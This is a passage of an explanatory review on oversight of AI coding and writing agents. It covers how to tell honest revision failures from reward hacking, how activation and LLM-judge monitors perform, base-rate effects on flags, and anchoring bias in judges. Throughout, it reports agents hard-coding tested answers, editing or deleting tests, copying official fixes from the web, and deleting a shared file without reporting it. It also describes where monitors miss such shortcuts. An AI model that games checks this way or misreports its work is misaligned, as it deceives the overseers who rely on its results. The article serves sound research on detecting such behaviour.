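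An agent may fail to correct its work because the feedback was unclear or incomplete. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using writing tasks that a program can check, such as producing a text of an exact length that includes certain words. After every draft, the program reported all the remaining errors, and the model had up to eight revisions to correct them. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the weakest of 19 models to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across the three kinds of task, 78.7% to 90.2% of failed runs contained an exact repeat of an earlier draft.

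Models differ in how well they revise as well as in the quality of their first drafts. Given the same drafts to revise, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen3 14B only 15.8%. Another Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged when the program prompted it to add 20 words.

### Innocent failures that resemble shortcuts

An agent can also fix the case a user reports but miss the rule behind it. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with tasks whose users understood only part of what they needed. In one, a user whose checkout kept timing out asked for a way to retry payments, not realising that timed-out payments had usually gone through. An agent that did as asked would charge customers twice. The user would then report the double charge, and the agent could try again.

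The eight strongest models fixed 45% of the reported requirements in the next submission and another 15% in the one after, but left 40% unfixed in both. They met 84% of these unfixed requirements when they received the full specification from the start, so most were within their ability. Liu and colleagues found that the models most often failed by fixing the consequence the user had named without meeting the underlying requirement.

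This looks a lot like Run B from the outside. Run B is harder to excuse because its code checks for the exact date in the test, but a narrow fix alone is weak evidence that an agent was trying to game the check.

Logs can mislead in a similar way. Liu and colleagues found that in 21% of 100 failed runs, the main problem was that the agent ran a replay that showed the violation but never corrected it in four submissions. A suspicious reader could take this as proof that the agent knew about the fault and hid it. Feng and colleagues found that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a helper function or stand-in instead. Such a test can make broken work look verified, whether or not the agent meant it to.

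These experiments didn't test for motives, so some of the failures could have been deliberate, but ordinary causes seem more likely for most of them. When a model was repeating itself, Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier conversation but kept the current draft and the feedback. The share of runs in which the next draft broke the repetition rose by 42.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49.2 for GLM-4 9B. The final success rate rose by only 10.8 and 5.0 points. In other models and tasks, deleting the conversation sometimes made repetition more likely. Since deleting the conversation can change the next draft this much, it would be odd to attribute the repetition to stubbornness or evasion.

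Nobody has a complete explanation for why models fail to use good feedback. *Feedback Friction* (2025) ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as causes.

### Revisions that add caution and little else

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, examined successive drafts of business reports on 43 gaming laptops. Teams of AI agents, each with a researcher, analyst, writer, critic and manager, wrote two reports on each laptop. For one report the manager could only comment, while for the other it could reject an agent's work and demand a revision, up to twice.

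In teams whose manager could send work back, the writer's first draft was statistically indistinguishable from the report by the team whose manager could only comment. The reports diverged once the manager sent work back. In the 31 runs where the writer revised, the second draft was 38 words longer on average and had 1.95 more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", per 1,000 words. The median revision kept 88% of the previous draft's text in the same order, and one revision changed nothing. A panel of five language models rated the final reports from teams that could revise as slightly less useful, at 4.62 out of 5 against 4.71 for the comment-only teams.

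Agachan and colleagues conclude that the writer softened its claims without reconsidering the analysis. That is plausible, but the overlap figure can't establish it, because changing a few words can change a recommendation. Extra hedging isn't necessarily bad, since it might express doubts that the first draft should have included. The lower ratings are weak evidence against that interpretation. When two people compared 20 pairs of reports, one preferred the versions without forced revision in 14 cases, and the other preferred them in only seven of 19.

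The added qualifications in these reports seem to have been mainly a reaction to the demand for another draft. This is hard for an overseer to detect, because a draft with more qualifications can look like the product of careful thought.

### When the feedback is wrong

A high incorporation rate is good only if the requests are right. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, separates two errors. In a false reversal, mistaken criticism leads the agent to break correct work. In a missed correction, the agent receives valid criticism and leaves the fault in place. Bui combines them as

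Balanced accuracy = [(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂] / 2

where *p*₁ is the rate of false reversals and *p*₂ is the share of valid criticisms that lead to a successful correction. An agent that ignores all feedback has *p*₁ = 0 and *p*₂ = 0, so it scores 0.5. So does an agent that gives in every time, breaking correct work whenever the criticism is mistaken and fixing every real fault.

In one set of code reviews, five Gemini models made false reversals in 8.9% to 28.4% of cases. In an example from the paper, an agent's code passed all 153 tests, the user complained without naming a failing case, and the agent rewrote the code and broke three tests. The rate fell to almost zero when the agents wrote down their main claims, supporting checks and confidence before reading the complaint. Writing the same notes after reading it helped very little.

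If an agent's work suddenly gets worse late in a trajectory, the agent may be responding to bad feedback. An overseer needs to check whether the criticism was correct before treating the agent's compliance or resistance as a warning sign.

### How unusual a pattern has to be

Agents often ignore feedback, make only cosmetic edits, or damage other parts of the work while revising, so these failures alone aren't evidence of a shortcut or deception. A pattern is suspicious only if it is more frequent or more specific than the failures the same agent produces when it is just revising badly.

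A revision that addresses none of the feedback is weak evidence of a hidden shortcut if honest revisions often do the same. Suppose an overseer believes that one revision in 100 hides a shortcut, then sees one that addresses none of the feedback. Suppose also that 22% of honest revisions do this, as in *Seq@K*, and 44% of revisions that hide a shortcut do. The observation doubles the odds of a hidden shortcut, but the probability is still only about 2%. If only one honest revision in 1,000 did this, the same observation would raise the probability to about 82%.

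The baseline has to come from the same model doing similar tasks. Qwen3 Coder Flash routinely resubmits an identical answer on the coding tasks in *Seq@K*, which would be surprising from Sonnet 4.6. Because models differ this much, an average from a published benchmark is a poor substitute. The baseline runs should also match in the type of feedback and in how much earlier conversation the agent can see, since both change how it revises. Ideally, the overseer would collect these runs on tasks where the shortcut in question isn't available.

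### Feedback that gives away the criteria

Improvement between drafts can be as misleading as failure. *Seq@K* tested the effects of different kinds of feedback on five models, using 30 tasks that required specialist knowledge. For each first attempt, the researchers counted how many of the failed requirements the best later attempt met.

| What the model received | Failed requirements repaired |
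|---|---|
| Critique written with the grading rubric | 73.8% |
| Critique written without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Only the verdict "failed" | 34.4% |
| Nothing (fresh, independent attempts) | 36.5% |

The model that was told only "failed" did no better than one that started over, so its apparent improvement probably came from having several tries. About half of the improvement in the top row appeared only when the critic knew the grading criteria. An overseer who credited all of that improvement to the agent would be like a teacher who grades an essay without asking how much help the student had.

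More revealing feedback is worth giving if the aim is to get good work, but it makes improvement weaker evidence of what the agent can do alone. Improvement after a bare "failed" is stronger evidence, as long as it exceeds what independent attempts achieve. In coding, telling Sonnet 4.6 only that it had failed raised its success rate by 17 to 26 percentage points over independent attempts. *Seq@K* attributes this to the model's ability to work out for itself why its code had failed.

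The record should include the exact wording of each feedback message and any attached test results. These details help evaluators detect shortcuts as well as measure ability. For example, if an error message shows the failing date and the expected answer, an agent can write Run B's special case from that message alone.

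## Finding shortcuts in a coding agent's record

Where an overseer should look for a shortcut depends on how the agent took it. Some shortcuts remain in the final code, where a careful reader can find them. The overseer can find others only by comparing the agent's files with the originals or reading the log of its commands.

| Where the evidence is | Typical shortcut | What the overseer has to keep |
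|---|---|---|
| In the final files | A special case for a tested input, or hard-coded answers | The final code |
| In the difference between drafts | A weakened or deleted test | The original tests as well |
| Only in the action log | A copied solution, or a test edited and then restored | Every command and file write |

In the date-parser example, Run B's special case appears in its final code, but only the action log shows that Run C copied the official fix. A hypothetical Run D could leave the parser broken and change the visible test to check "17 March 2026" instead of "7 March 2026". The edited test would pass and look normal to anyone who hasn't seen the original.

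An overseer who has the official fix can sometimes recognise a copy without a log. A match of several hundred lines, including comments, is strong evidence of copying. The match in Run C is hardly any evidence, because the run added only a question mark and Run A wrote the same thing independently.

### Hard-coded answers in the final code

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching shortcuts on 154 hard competition programming problems. The agents could open and edit the visible test cases and the script that ran them. The researchers held back up to ten tests per problem, checked whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files, and used language-model judges to classify each solution. They gave the judges only the problem and the final solution. A person then reviewed everything any method flagged.

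The hidden tests did not reliably identify shortcuts. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, but only seven were clear shortcuts. Three more were what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, such as code that solves small inputs properly and prints 0 for all large ones. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every hidden test because the problem's test cases covered the possible inputs badly. Some of its hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests, so an overseer who examines only passing runs would miss them.

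The judges did much better. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one submission and missed no known shortcut, and GPT-4.1 made no errors. But the judges' test set contained only 12 real shortcuts, and a shortcut that every method missed would have counted as honest.

On the nine other problems, where the tests rejected valid answers or contained mistakes, GPT-5 missed two shortcuts and reported two that weren't there. Both of the shortcuts it missed involved an incorrect test. Since the judge couldn't see the tests, code written to match a wrong answer looked like an honest mistake. So the judge may need to see the tests even when the shortcut is in the final code.

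A competition solution is also a short, self-contained program, so it is easy to judge. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers found judges substantially less accurate on SWE-bench, whose tasks come from large software projects.

Hidden tests work better when the experimenters know in advance what the shortcut is. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted shortcuts in data that agents had to model. In one task, the public test set contained near-copies of the training examples, so an agent could look up answers instead of predicting them. A second test set, hidden from the agents, had no such copies. On the tasks that measured prediction error, the median increase in error on the hidden set was about 80 times as large for runs that the judges called reward hacking as for the other runs. The judges had seen these scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm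 their verdicts. Most of the other runs also did slightly worse on the hidden set, so an overseer has to look at how much worse a run did.

The agent must also be kept from accessing hidden tests. In Cursor's audit, Jain describes an agent that obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the error message the tests checked for.

### Edited tests

Comparing the test files with the originals takes little work and would catch Run D immediately, but it also flags harmless changes. In EvilGenie, Google's Gemini CLI deleted test files in five runs, always after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. In a sixth run it removed the time limit from the testing script, but its solution was correct under the original script too. Gabor and colleagues counted the edit as reward hacking and the deletions as a milder kind of misbehaviour, although none of the six changes was needed to pass.

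It helps to record separately whether an agent attempted a shortcut and whether the attempt could have worked. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, marks shortcuts as "present" or "effective". If an agent weakens a test and the grader then overwrites the edited file, the shortcut is present but not effective.

CAISI found that five models changed expected outputs, suppressed errors or skipped failing tests on SWE-bench Verified. The grader restored the test files before scoring, so the edits didn't improve their scores. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges where the agent has to find a secret string, all 14 models tried at least once to guess the string, and none succeeded. Across most of CAISI's benchmarks, attempted shortcuts were much more common than successful ones.

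Whether a failed attempt matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. It doesn't inflate the score, but the same edit to the tests might succeed against a grader that doesn't restore them. A guessed string is a less clear case, because a person who was stuck might well try one. *BenchShield* (2026) explains that a transcript shows what the agent attempted, but the overseer needs the grader's source code to know which attempts could affect the result.

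### Shortcuts that only the log shows

The clearest examples of copying in CAISI's review come from Cybench. Many of its challenges have published walkthroughs. GPT-5 found a secret string on the web and submitted it in three instances, and OpenAI's o3 did so once. The submitted string is the same however the agent found it, so the final output contains no evidence of the copying.

CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit a specified software vulnerability, had a similar problem without any copying. The grader checked only for an effect, such as the target server going down. GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. This produced the effect the grader checked for, so a reviewer could tell only from the log of commands that the agent had ignored the vulnerability.

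CAISI used a language model to search its logs, and people checked every successful case it reported. The checks make the reported cases credible. The search may have missed others, so the counts are better read as minimums.

Copying was much more common in Cursor's audit of 731 runs by Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. An AI agent read each full run without knowing whether it had passed. The auditing agent found that in 57% of runs, the model had found the official fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In another 9%, the model had extracted the fix from the project's change history.

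Jain then removed the change history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. These drops support the auditor's finding that some newer models relied on access to known fixes, and they don't depend on how the auditor read the logs.

The two results also show that a log can prove an agent copied a fix, but not that it needed to. Retrieved fixes made up 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes, or about 55 percentage points of its score, but blocking access lowered its score by only 14 points. Unless it still found ways to copy, it could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of the tasks with retrieved fixes on its own.

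### HackTrace's detection experiment

*HackTrace*, from October 2026, tested automatic monitors on a much larger scale, using 173,561 runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In each run, the model had up to three turns to solve a competition programming problem and received test results between turns. It could edit both its solution and the visible tests in one setting, but only its solution in the other.

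The prompts encouraged shortcuts by telling the model that its only goal was to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". When the tests were read-only, the prompts added that printing the expected outputs would count as success. The experiment therefore measures how well monitors recognise shortcuts, but it can't show how often models take them without such encouragement.

For most runs, GPT-5.4 decided whether the model had taken a shortcut. It saw the problem, the original and final tests, the final solution and the test results. A person who labelled 305 of the runs without seeing its verdicts agreed with the final labels on 97.0% of them. Each run then had two labels:

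- **Attempt:** the final files contain a shortcut, whether or not it worked.
- **Successful exploit:** the final files contain a shortcut, the solution passes the visible tests, and it fails the hidden ones.

An agent that empties the test file but still doesn't pass has attempted an exploit without succeeding. This distinction matters a lot for training a monitor. The table gives AUCs for four monitors that read a model's internal activations, measured on problems with editable tests. Each AUC compares runs on the same problem, so a monitor can't score well just by recognising which problems agents tend to cheat on.

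| Monitor trained on | AUC for attempts | AUC for successful exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 0.962–0.998 | 0.721–0.819 |
| Successful exploits | 0.133–0.650 | 0.882–0.987 |

An AUC of 0.133 is far worse than guessing and means that the monitor usually rated an attempted shortcut as less suspicious than an honest run. Most attempts on these problems failed (333 of the 2,478 in the test data were successful exploits), and a monitor trained on successes had learned to treat failed attempts as negative examples. Even after the researchers restricted the training data to editable tests, one such monitor could not separate failed shortcuts from honest failures (AUC 0.47), though it could separate successful shortcuts from honest passes (AUC 0.85).

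The difference was much smaller with read-only tests, and some monitors did about equally well with either kind of training. Still, an overseer who builds a monitor from known cases of successful cheating should check that it also detects failed attempts.

The final files contained most of the evidence. A simple classifier used 22 features, including how the tests had changed and how many of the visible inputs and expected outputs appeared literally in the solution. It reached an AUC of 0.985 across both settings. Adding the model's internal activations raised this to 0.997.

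A small improvement in AUC can mean a much higher detection rate at the threshold an overseer uses. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of honest runs, the 22 features caught 75% of shortcuts and the combined monitor caught 99%.

The results also support sorting shortcuts by where they leave evidence. When the agent could edit the tests, 15 features describing changes to the tests were enough to reach an AUC of 0.988. When the tests were read-only, the same features had an AUC of exactly 0.5 because the tests had not changed.

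However, *HackTrace* doesn't measure what the full history adds. Its labels come from the final files and the original tests, the same files the 22 features describe, so those features unsurprisingly did well. A model that weakened a test in its first turn and restored it in its second would count as honest. The agents also had no project history or internet access, so none of them could take Run C's shortcut.

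The near-perfect scores may not carry over to unfamiliar shortcuts either. The monitors' AUC for detecting test tampering fell to between 0.76 and 0.82 when their training data contained no examples of it.

### Judging the final output or the whole run

Few studies directly compare judges that see only the final output with judges that see the whole run, but *HackTrace* includes a partial comparison. One of its monitors adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" to a transcript, runs the model on it, and classifies the model's internal activations at the end. One version of this monitor saw only the final files, and another saw the full conversation.

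For attempts, the version with only the final files had an AUC of 0.993, and the version with the full conversation had 0.990. For successful exploits, the full conversation raised the AUC from about 0.96 to 0.99, possibly because it included earlier test results. This is weak evidence about the value of a history, since the conversations were at most three turns long and the labels excluded anything the model had undone.

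Longer records don't always lead to better judgments. *BenchShield* gave a language model the task, the agent's full trajectory and the test result, but withheld the host computer's records of the run. The judge was right only 36.4% of the time. It missed 65% of the shortcuts and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs.

*BenchShield* concludes that the trajectory alone doesn't contain enough information for reliable detection. The result doesn't quite show this, though it may be true. A judge with no useful information should be right about half the time, but this one was wrong so often that reversing its verdicts would have made them more accurate. It may have applied a different definition of cheating, or the legitimate runs may have looked unusually suspicious. EvilGenie's judges did far better, but that doesn't show that less evidence is preferable, because the tasks and shortcuts were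 so different.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) found in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* that GPT-5.2 detected shortcuts better when it could compare several coding conversations than when it judged each one alone. Its score rose from 45% to 63% on an F1 average, which penalises both missed shortcuts and false alarms. The test used 517 conversations, averaging about 26 messages each, and roughly half contained a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.5 had generated the conversations, with instructions to make the shortcuts subtle, so real ones may be easier or harder to spot.

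The judges did better when more of the conversations in a group were honest. This suggests that an overseer who compares an agent's runs with one another may mistake a shortcut for normal behaviour if most of the runs contain it, as with Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro.

A better experiment would give the same judge the final files, then the earlier drafts, then the action log, and measure its accuracy at each stage. The labels would have to come from a fuller record than the judge sees, such as the host computer's log of file writes and network requests. Otherwise, the experiment would label some hidden shortcuts as honest work.

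### Passing runs with a poor history

An agent can also pass without taking a shortcut but work so badly that the pass seems partly accidental. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "lucky pass". The signs include repeating a failed edit without working out why it failed, repeatedly breaking and repairing the same code, and never verifying the result.

They studied 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A program labelled each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. For each task, it then merged several passing runs into a map of known routes to a solution, always leaving out the run it was about to score. The score was

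*q* = 0.25·*coverage* + 0.25·*coherence* + 0.18·*stages* + 0.12·*workflow* + 0.10·*alignment* + 0.10·*outcome*

with every part on a scale from 0 to 100.

- *Coverage* is how much of the closest known route the run followed.
- *Coherence* is higher when the agent moves forward from exploring to editing to testing, and lower when it backtracks or retries blindly.
- *Stages* is the share of the expected kinds of step that appear at all.
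- *Workflow* compares the order of those kinds of step with the known route.
- *Alignment* measures how well individual steps match the map, and in what order.
- *Outcome* is 100 for every passing run.

A passing run with a score below 47 counted as lucky. There were 122 of these, or 10.7%, and the rate ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

| Type of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated, poorly organised attempts until one worked | 42 |
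| Partial fix that the tests didn't catch | 41 |
| Short run with no verification | 19 |
| Unusual but valid approach | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

The 10.7% shouldn't be read as a rate of cheating, because only the partial fixes look much like a shortcut, and many of those may be honest mistakes. Sahoo and colleagues' categories also include 15 runs that took a valid but different approach, so the score partly penalises unusual approaches. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary too, since it came from a small pilot where a threshold of 46.4 best separated passing from failing runs on a score with different components.

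A run that copied the official fix could do well on this measure. The agent in Run C reads some files, makes one tidy edit and runs the test. If other passing runs had also searched the project's history, the map would include that search as part of a known route to success.

Lucky passes were much more common than the successful shortcuts that CAISI confirmed on the same benchmark, so an overseer who treats every poor history as cheating will probably be wrong most of the time.

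### How often a flag is right

Even a very accurate monitor can be wrong in most of its flags if cheating is rare. Let *p* be the share of runs that cheat, *r* the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags, and *f* the share of honest runs that it flags. Then

Share of flags that are right = *rp* / [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

*HackTrace's* combined monitor had *r* = 99% at *f* = 1%. *HackTrace* also reports how often shortcuts occur without encouragement. With read-only tests and a neutral prompt, Qwen3-8B took a shortcut in 0.9% of 4,000 runs.

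For a much higher rate, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests, measured how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the December results, gives a rate of 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Here is how the same monitor would perform on 10,000 runs at each rate:

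| | 0.9% of runs cheat | 50.9% of runs cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs flagged | 89 of 90 | 5,039 of 5,090 |
| Honest runs flagged | 99 of 9,910 | 49 of 4,910 |
| Flags that are right | 47% | 99% |

The comparison isolates the effect of the base rate. It doesn't predict how the monitor would do on Gray Swan's tests, because the two settings differ in almost every respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A monitor trained on hard-coded answers and edited tests might not flag that as cheating.

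The base rate varies between models, as revision habits do. Gray Swan's rates include 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. With the same *r* and *f*, 44% of the flags on Astra would be right, and 90% of those on Neon.

The base rate also depends on what the agent can do. When Qwen3-8B could edit the tests, it took shortcuts in 19.5% of runs, even with "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" removed from the prompt. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a similar contrast on security challenges. CAISI had found cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs, but in Kouremetis's audit of 22 models, about 15% of attempts passed by cheating (the average pass rate was 41.5%, and the average rate of honest solutions was 26.1%). The strictest instructions against cheating reduced it considerably but didn't eliminate it.

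A monitor's error rates can also change between settings. On the neutral read-only runs, one of *HackTrace's* monitors that used only internal activations caught 86% of the 37 shortcuts and flagged 0.3% of the honest runs. That is about 32 correct flags and 12 false ones, so 73% of the flags were correct. With so few shortcuts, this estimate is rough, but it is higher than the 47% in the table because honest runs produced fewer false alarms.

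An overseer can't reliably estimate the amount of cheating from the number of flags. In the table's low-rate example, the monitor flags 188 runs in 10,000. If it actually flags 1.5% of honest runs instead of 1%, then with the same number of flags, only about 0.4% of runs involve cheating. Checking a random sample of the flagged runs by hand gives a much better idea of how many flags are right, and checking some unflagged runs gives an idea of what the monitor misses.

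Raising the threshold also helps when cheating is rare. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, *HackTrace's* combined monitor still caught 92% of shortcuts on the main test data. If 0.9% of runs involved cheating, 89% of its flags would be correct. In 10,000 runs, the overseer would miss about six more cheating runs than at the lower threshold, but would avoid about 89 false alarms.

The better threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If a person reads every flagged run, 188 out of 10,000 is a manageable number to check, and 99 false alarms may be acceptable for catching almost every shortcut. If the overseer automatically rejects every flagged run, it will throw out more honest runs than cheating ones.

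## How seeing earlier drafts changes a judge's score

An overseer who reads an agent's history to catch shortcuts usually also has to judge how good the last draft is, and seeing the earlier drafts could push that score too high or too low. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, which deals with people who grade one essay after another, distinguishes contrast effects, where a weak essay makes the next one look better than it is, from assimilation effects, where the low opinion carries over and lowers the next score. Successive drafts of the same work could plausibly cause either effect, and experiments with AI judges have found scores moving both ways.

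### A model that graded its own rewrites

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues ran the founding experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models that are now very old. They started with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. In each trajectory, the same model acted as a judge, which scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements, and as an author, which then rewrote the essay. This cycle ran five times. The judge and the author could each see either one or three previous rounds, which made four settings and 92 trajectories per model.

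Three people also graded every essay against the same rubric, and none saw two drafts from the same trajectory. For another comparison, the same model graded each essay without seeing the earlier conversation.

With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop raised its scores and kept them high, while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. When the same model judged single essays, its scores stayed close to the human scores. The judge in the loop and the humans agreed well only on grammar and punctuation, which both scored as steadily improving. With GPT-4, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was smaller, and the human scores were still rising in the later rounds.

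In one published trajectory, the scores followed the text only loosely. A student wrote about leading a choral speaking team, and the judge gave the essay 5 for detail and asked for more vivid description. The author mostly swapped in synonyms, such as "muttered to myself" for "said to myself", and the detail score rose to 8. Later the author returned the essay unchanged, and the detail score dropped from 9 to 7. Some of this variation is probably random, because the researchers didn't set the model to always give its most likely answer.

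### Other explanations for the inflated scores

The same model graded the same essays inside and outside the loop, so something in the conversation must have raised the scores. Besides earlier drafts, the conversation contained the judge's previous scores and advice. If the judge has just recommended vivid description, it may give a higher score to any edit that looks like a response. Pan and colleagues didn't test the effects of the drafts, scores and advice separately.

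They also always used the same model as author and judge. Their explanation is that the two roles misread the rubric in the same way, so the author could make an essay worse in ways the judge mistook for improvement. A different model might not have made the same mistakes.

The four settings are also hard to reconcile with a simple effect of history. The gap between judge and humans lost statistical significance whenever the author and the judge saw different numbers of previous rounds. In one of these settings the judge saw three rounds, which is more history than it had when both roles saw only one, yet the gap was clear only in the latter. If reading earlier drafts inflated scores by itself, more of them shouldn't have helped. (With 23 essays per setting, the experiment could have missed a real gap.)

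Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. In it, agents from the GPT-5.6 generation draft patents, and a separately run judge criticises each draft. Over four rounds, the average score of the agent with the least reasoning time rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10. When the agent revised without seeing the criticism, it reached 6.33.

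This judge read only the current draft, but its scores were still too generous. On 22 drafts that a patent attorney also graded, its scores averaged 1.85 points higher than the attorney's. The two agreed fairly well about which drafts had better figures (a correlation of 0.83) but hardly at all about which had stronger claims (0.10). The attorney didn't grade successive rounds, so we can't tell whether the gap grew as the agent revised. An overseer who wants an independent score should probably not use the judge whose criticism guided the revisions, even if that judge never sees an earlier draft.

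### Earlier scores affect later ones

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) took 20 texts written by GPT-5.2 and had eight other models grade them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts never changed, but in one condition the judge also read that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and what score it had supposedly received before, which was a random number below 4.

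Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the texts 0.71 lower on average, and its pass rate was 22 percentage points lower. GPT-4.1 scored them 0.41 lower, while Llama 3.1 8B's scores barely changed. The effect was weakest in code review, at 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 in summaries, creative writing and factual answers. This is mildly encouraging for people who oversee coding agents, though there were only five code reviews.

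These scores moved in the opposite direction from those in the essay loop. One likely reason is that the earlier scores here were always failing grades, and the judges had no weaker draft to compare the text with. The experiment measures the effect of a label and an earlier verdict, so it does not show what happens when a judge reads the drafts themselves or learns of a high earlier score. The judges also could not have known that the earlier score was random. Giving some weight to a colleague's score is reasonable, but it makes the second score depend on the first.

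In a second test, GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 marketing messages that an older classifier had put in the wrong category. It corrected 21.6% of the errors when it didn't see the old label and only 11.3% when it did. An overseer who passes one monitor's verdict to the next may therefore weaken the second check.

Telling the judge to ignore the history didn't reliably stop it from affecting the judgment. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points without a warning and 0.46 with one. Asking it to reason through the criteria step by step increased the drop to 0.63. The warning worked better in the marketing task, where it removed the average loss of accuracy on messages that the old classifier had labelled correctly. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave out irrelevant history where possible.

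Like earlier scores, an agent's written reasoning can mislead a judge. *Gaming the Judge* (Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2026) found that changes to this reasoning can sway a model judge even when the agent's actions stay the same.

### Human graders who knew about earlier versions

People are similarly sensitive to earlier verdicts. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Prior and Prejudice*, asked 133 inexperienced reviewers to assess machine-learning papers and told a random subset that the paper had been rejected before. Those reviewers scored papers 0.78 points lower than the others did on a 10-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 1.30. They hadn't read an earlier version, so they were reacting to the rejection alone.

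Seeing a weaker version first may do less harm. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023), 108 researchers reviewed a fake paper whose main result was an animated graph. For half of them, the animation was stuck on its first frame, which made the paper's method look almost useless. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, showed them the working graph and invited them to revise. Their average overall score rose from 5.52 to 5.91 out of 10, close to the 6.04 from reviewers who had seen the working graph from the start. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

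The researchers deliberately used a technical fault so that reviewers wouldn't hold the error against the paper's authors. But a judge might well hold a bad first draft against an agent, because the draft is the agent's own work. The trial therefore suggests that people can update properly when the evidence changes, but it doesn't show whether they would forgive a real mistake.

Teachers who have followed a student's work may also grade it too generously. In *Leniency and halo effects in marking undergraduate short research projects* (McKinstry, Cameron and colleagues, 2004), supervisors at Edinburgh's medical school gave higher marks to reports by students they had worked with for eight weeks than did second markers who didn't know the student or the project. The difference was a little under half the step from A− to A. Watching the work develop may explain some of it, but supervisors also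 had personal ties to their students and reputations to protect. The study can't separate these causes, and most of them wouldn't apply to an AI judge reading a log.

### Scoring the draft and the history separately

These results suggest a three-part procedure. One judge scores the last draft without seeing how the agent produced it. Another judge examines the history and reports anything wrong with the process. A person or a third judge then reviews the cases where the two disagree. No published experiment appears to have tested the whole procedure on AI agents, but several have tested parts of it.

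The first judge should not see the drafts, the feedback or any earlier scores, but it should see everything it needs to check the work. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that wrongly claimed its sources didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that read only the answer found no error in three attempts. Once it could read the sources, it pointed to the passage with the price range.

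Missing material can also make a judge's advice harmful. When a model revised its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions, the share of instructions it followed fell from 84% to 70%. Simply asking the model to revise raised the share to 87%. So the judge of the date parser should see the bug report, the requirements, the original code and the tests. Only the agent's intermediate attempts should stay hidden.

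For tasks with a single right answer, the judge can also work out its own answer before reading the agent's. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), this reduced the rate at which a judge accepted wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. The method is much less useful for an essay or a large program, which could be done well in many different ways.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) offers some evidence that a simpler procedure, giving one judge the full record and asking it to score only the final output, doesn't work well. The experiment inserted single faults into otherwise correct agent runs at a simulated customer-support desk. For example, the agent might issue a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible, then send the same reply as in the correct run. A judge that saw only the reply had no way to detect such a fault. When the same model saw every step and was instructed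 to check them, it caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the 100 correct runs.

Mohammadi then showed the judge every step but told it to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. It still flagged every run in which the agent had skipped the eligibility check or refunded the wrong amount, including 25 where the reply stated the refund correctly. The judge was right that something had gone wrong, but it was no longer judging the reply. An overseer who wants to score only the final output has to withhold the earlier steps from the judge.

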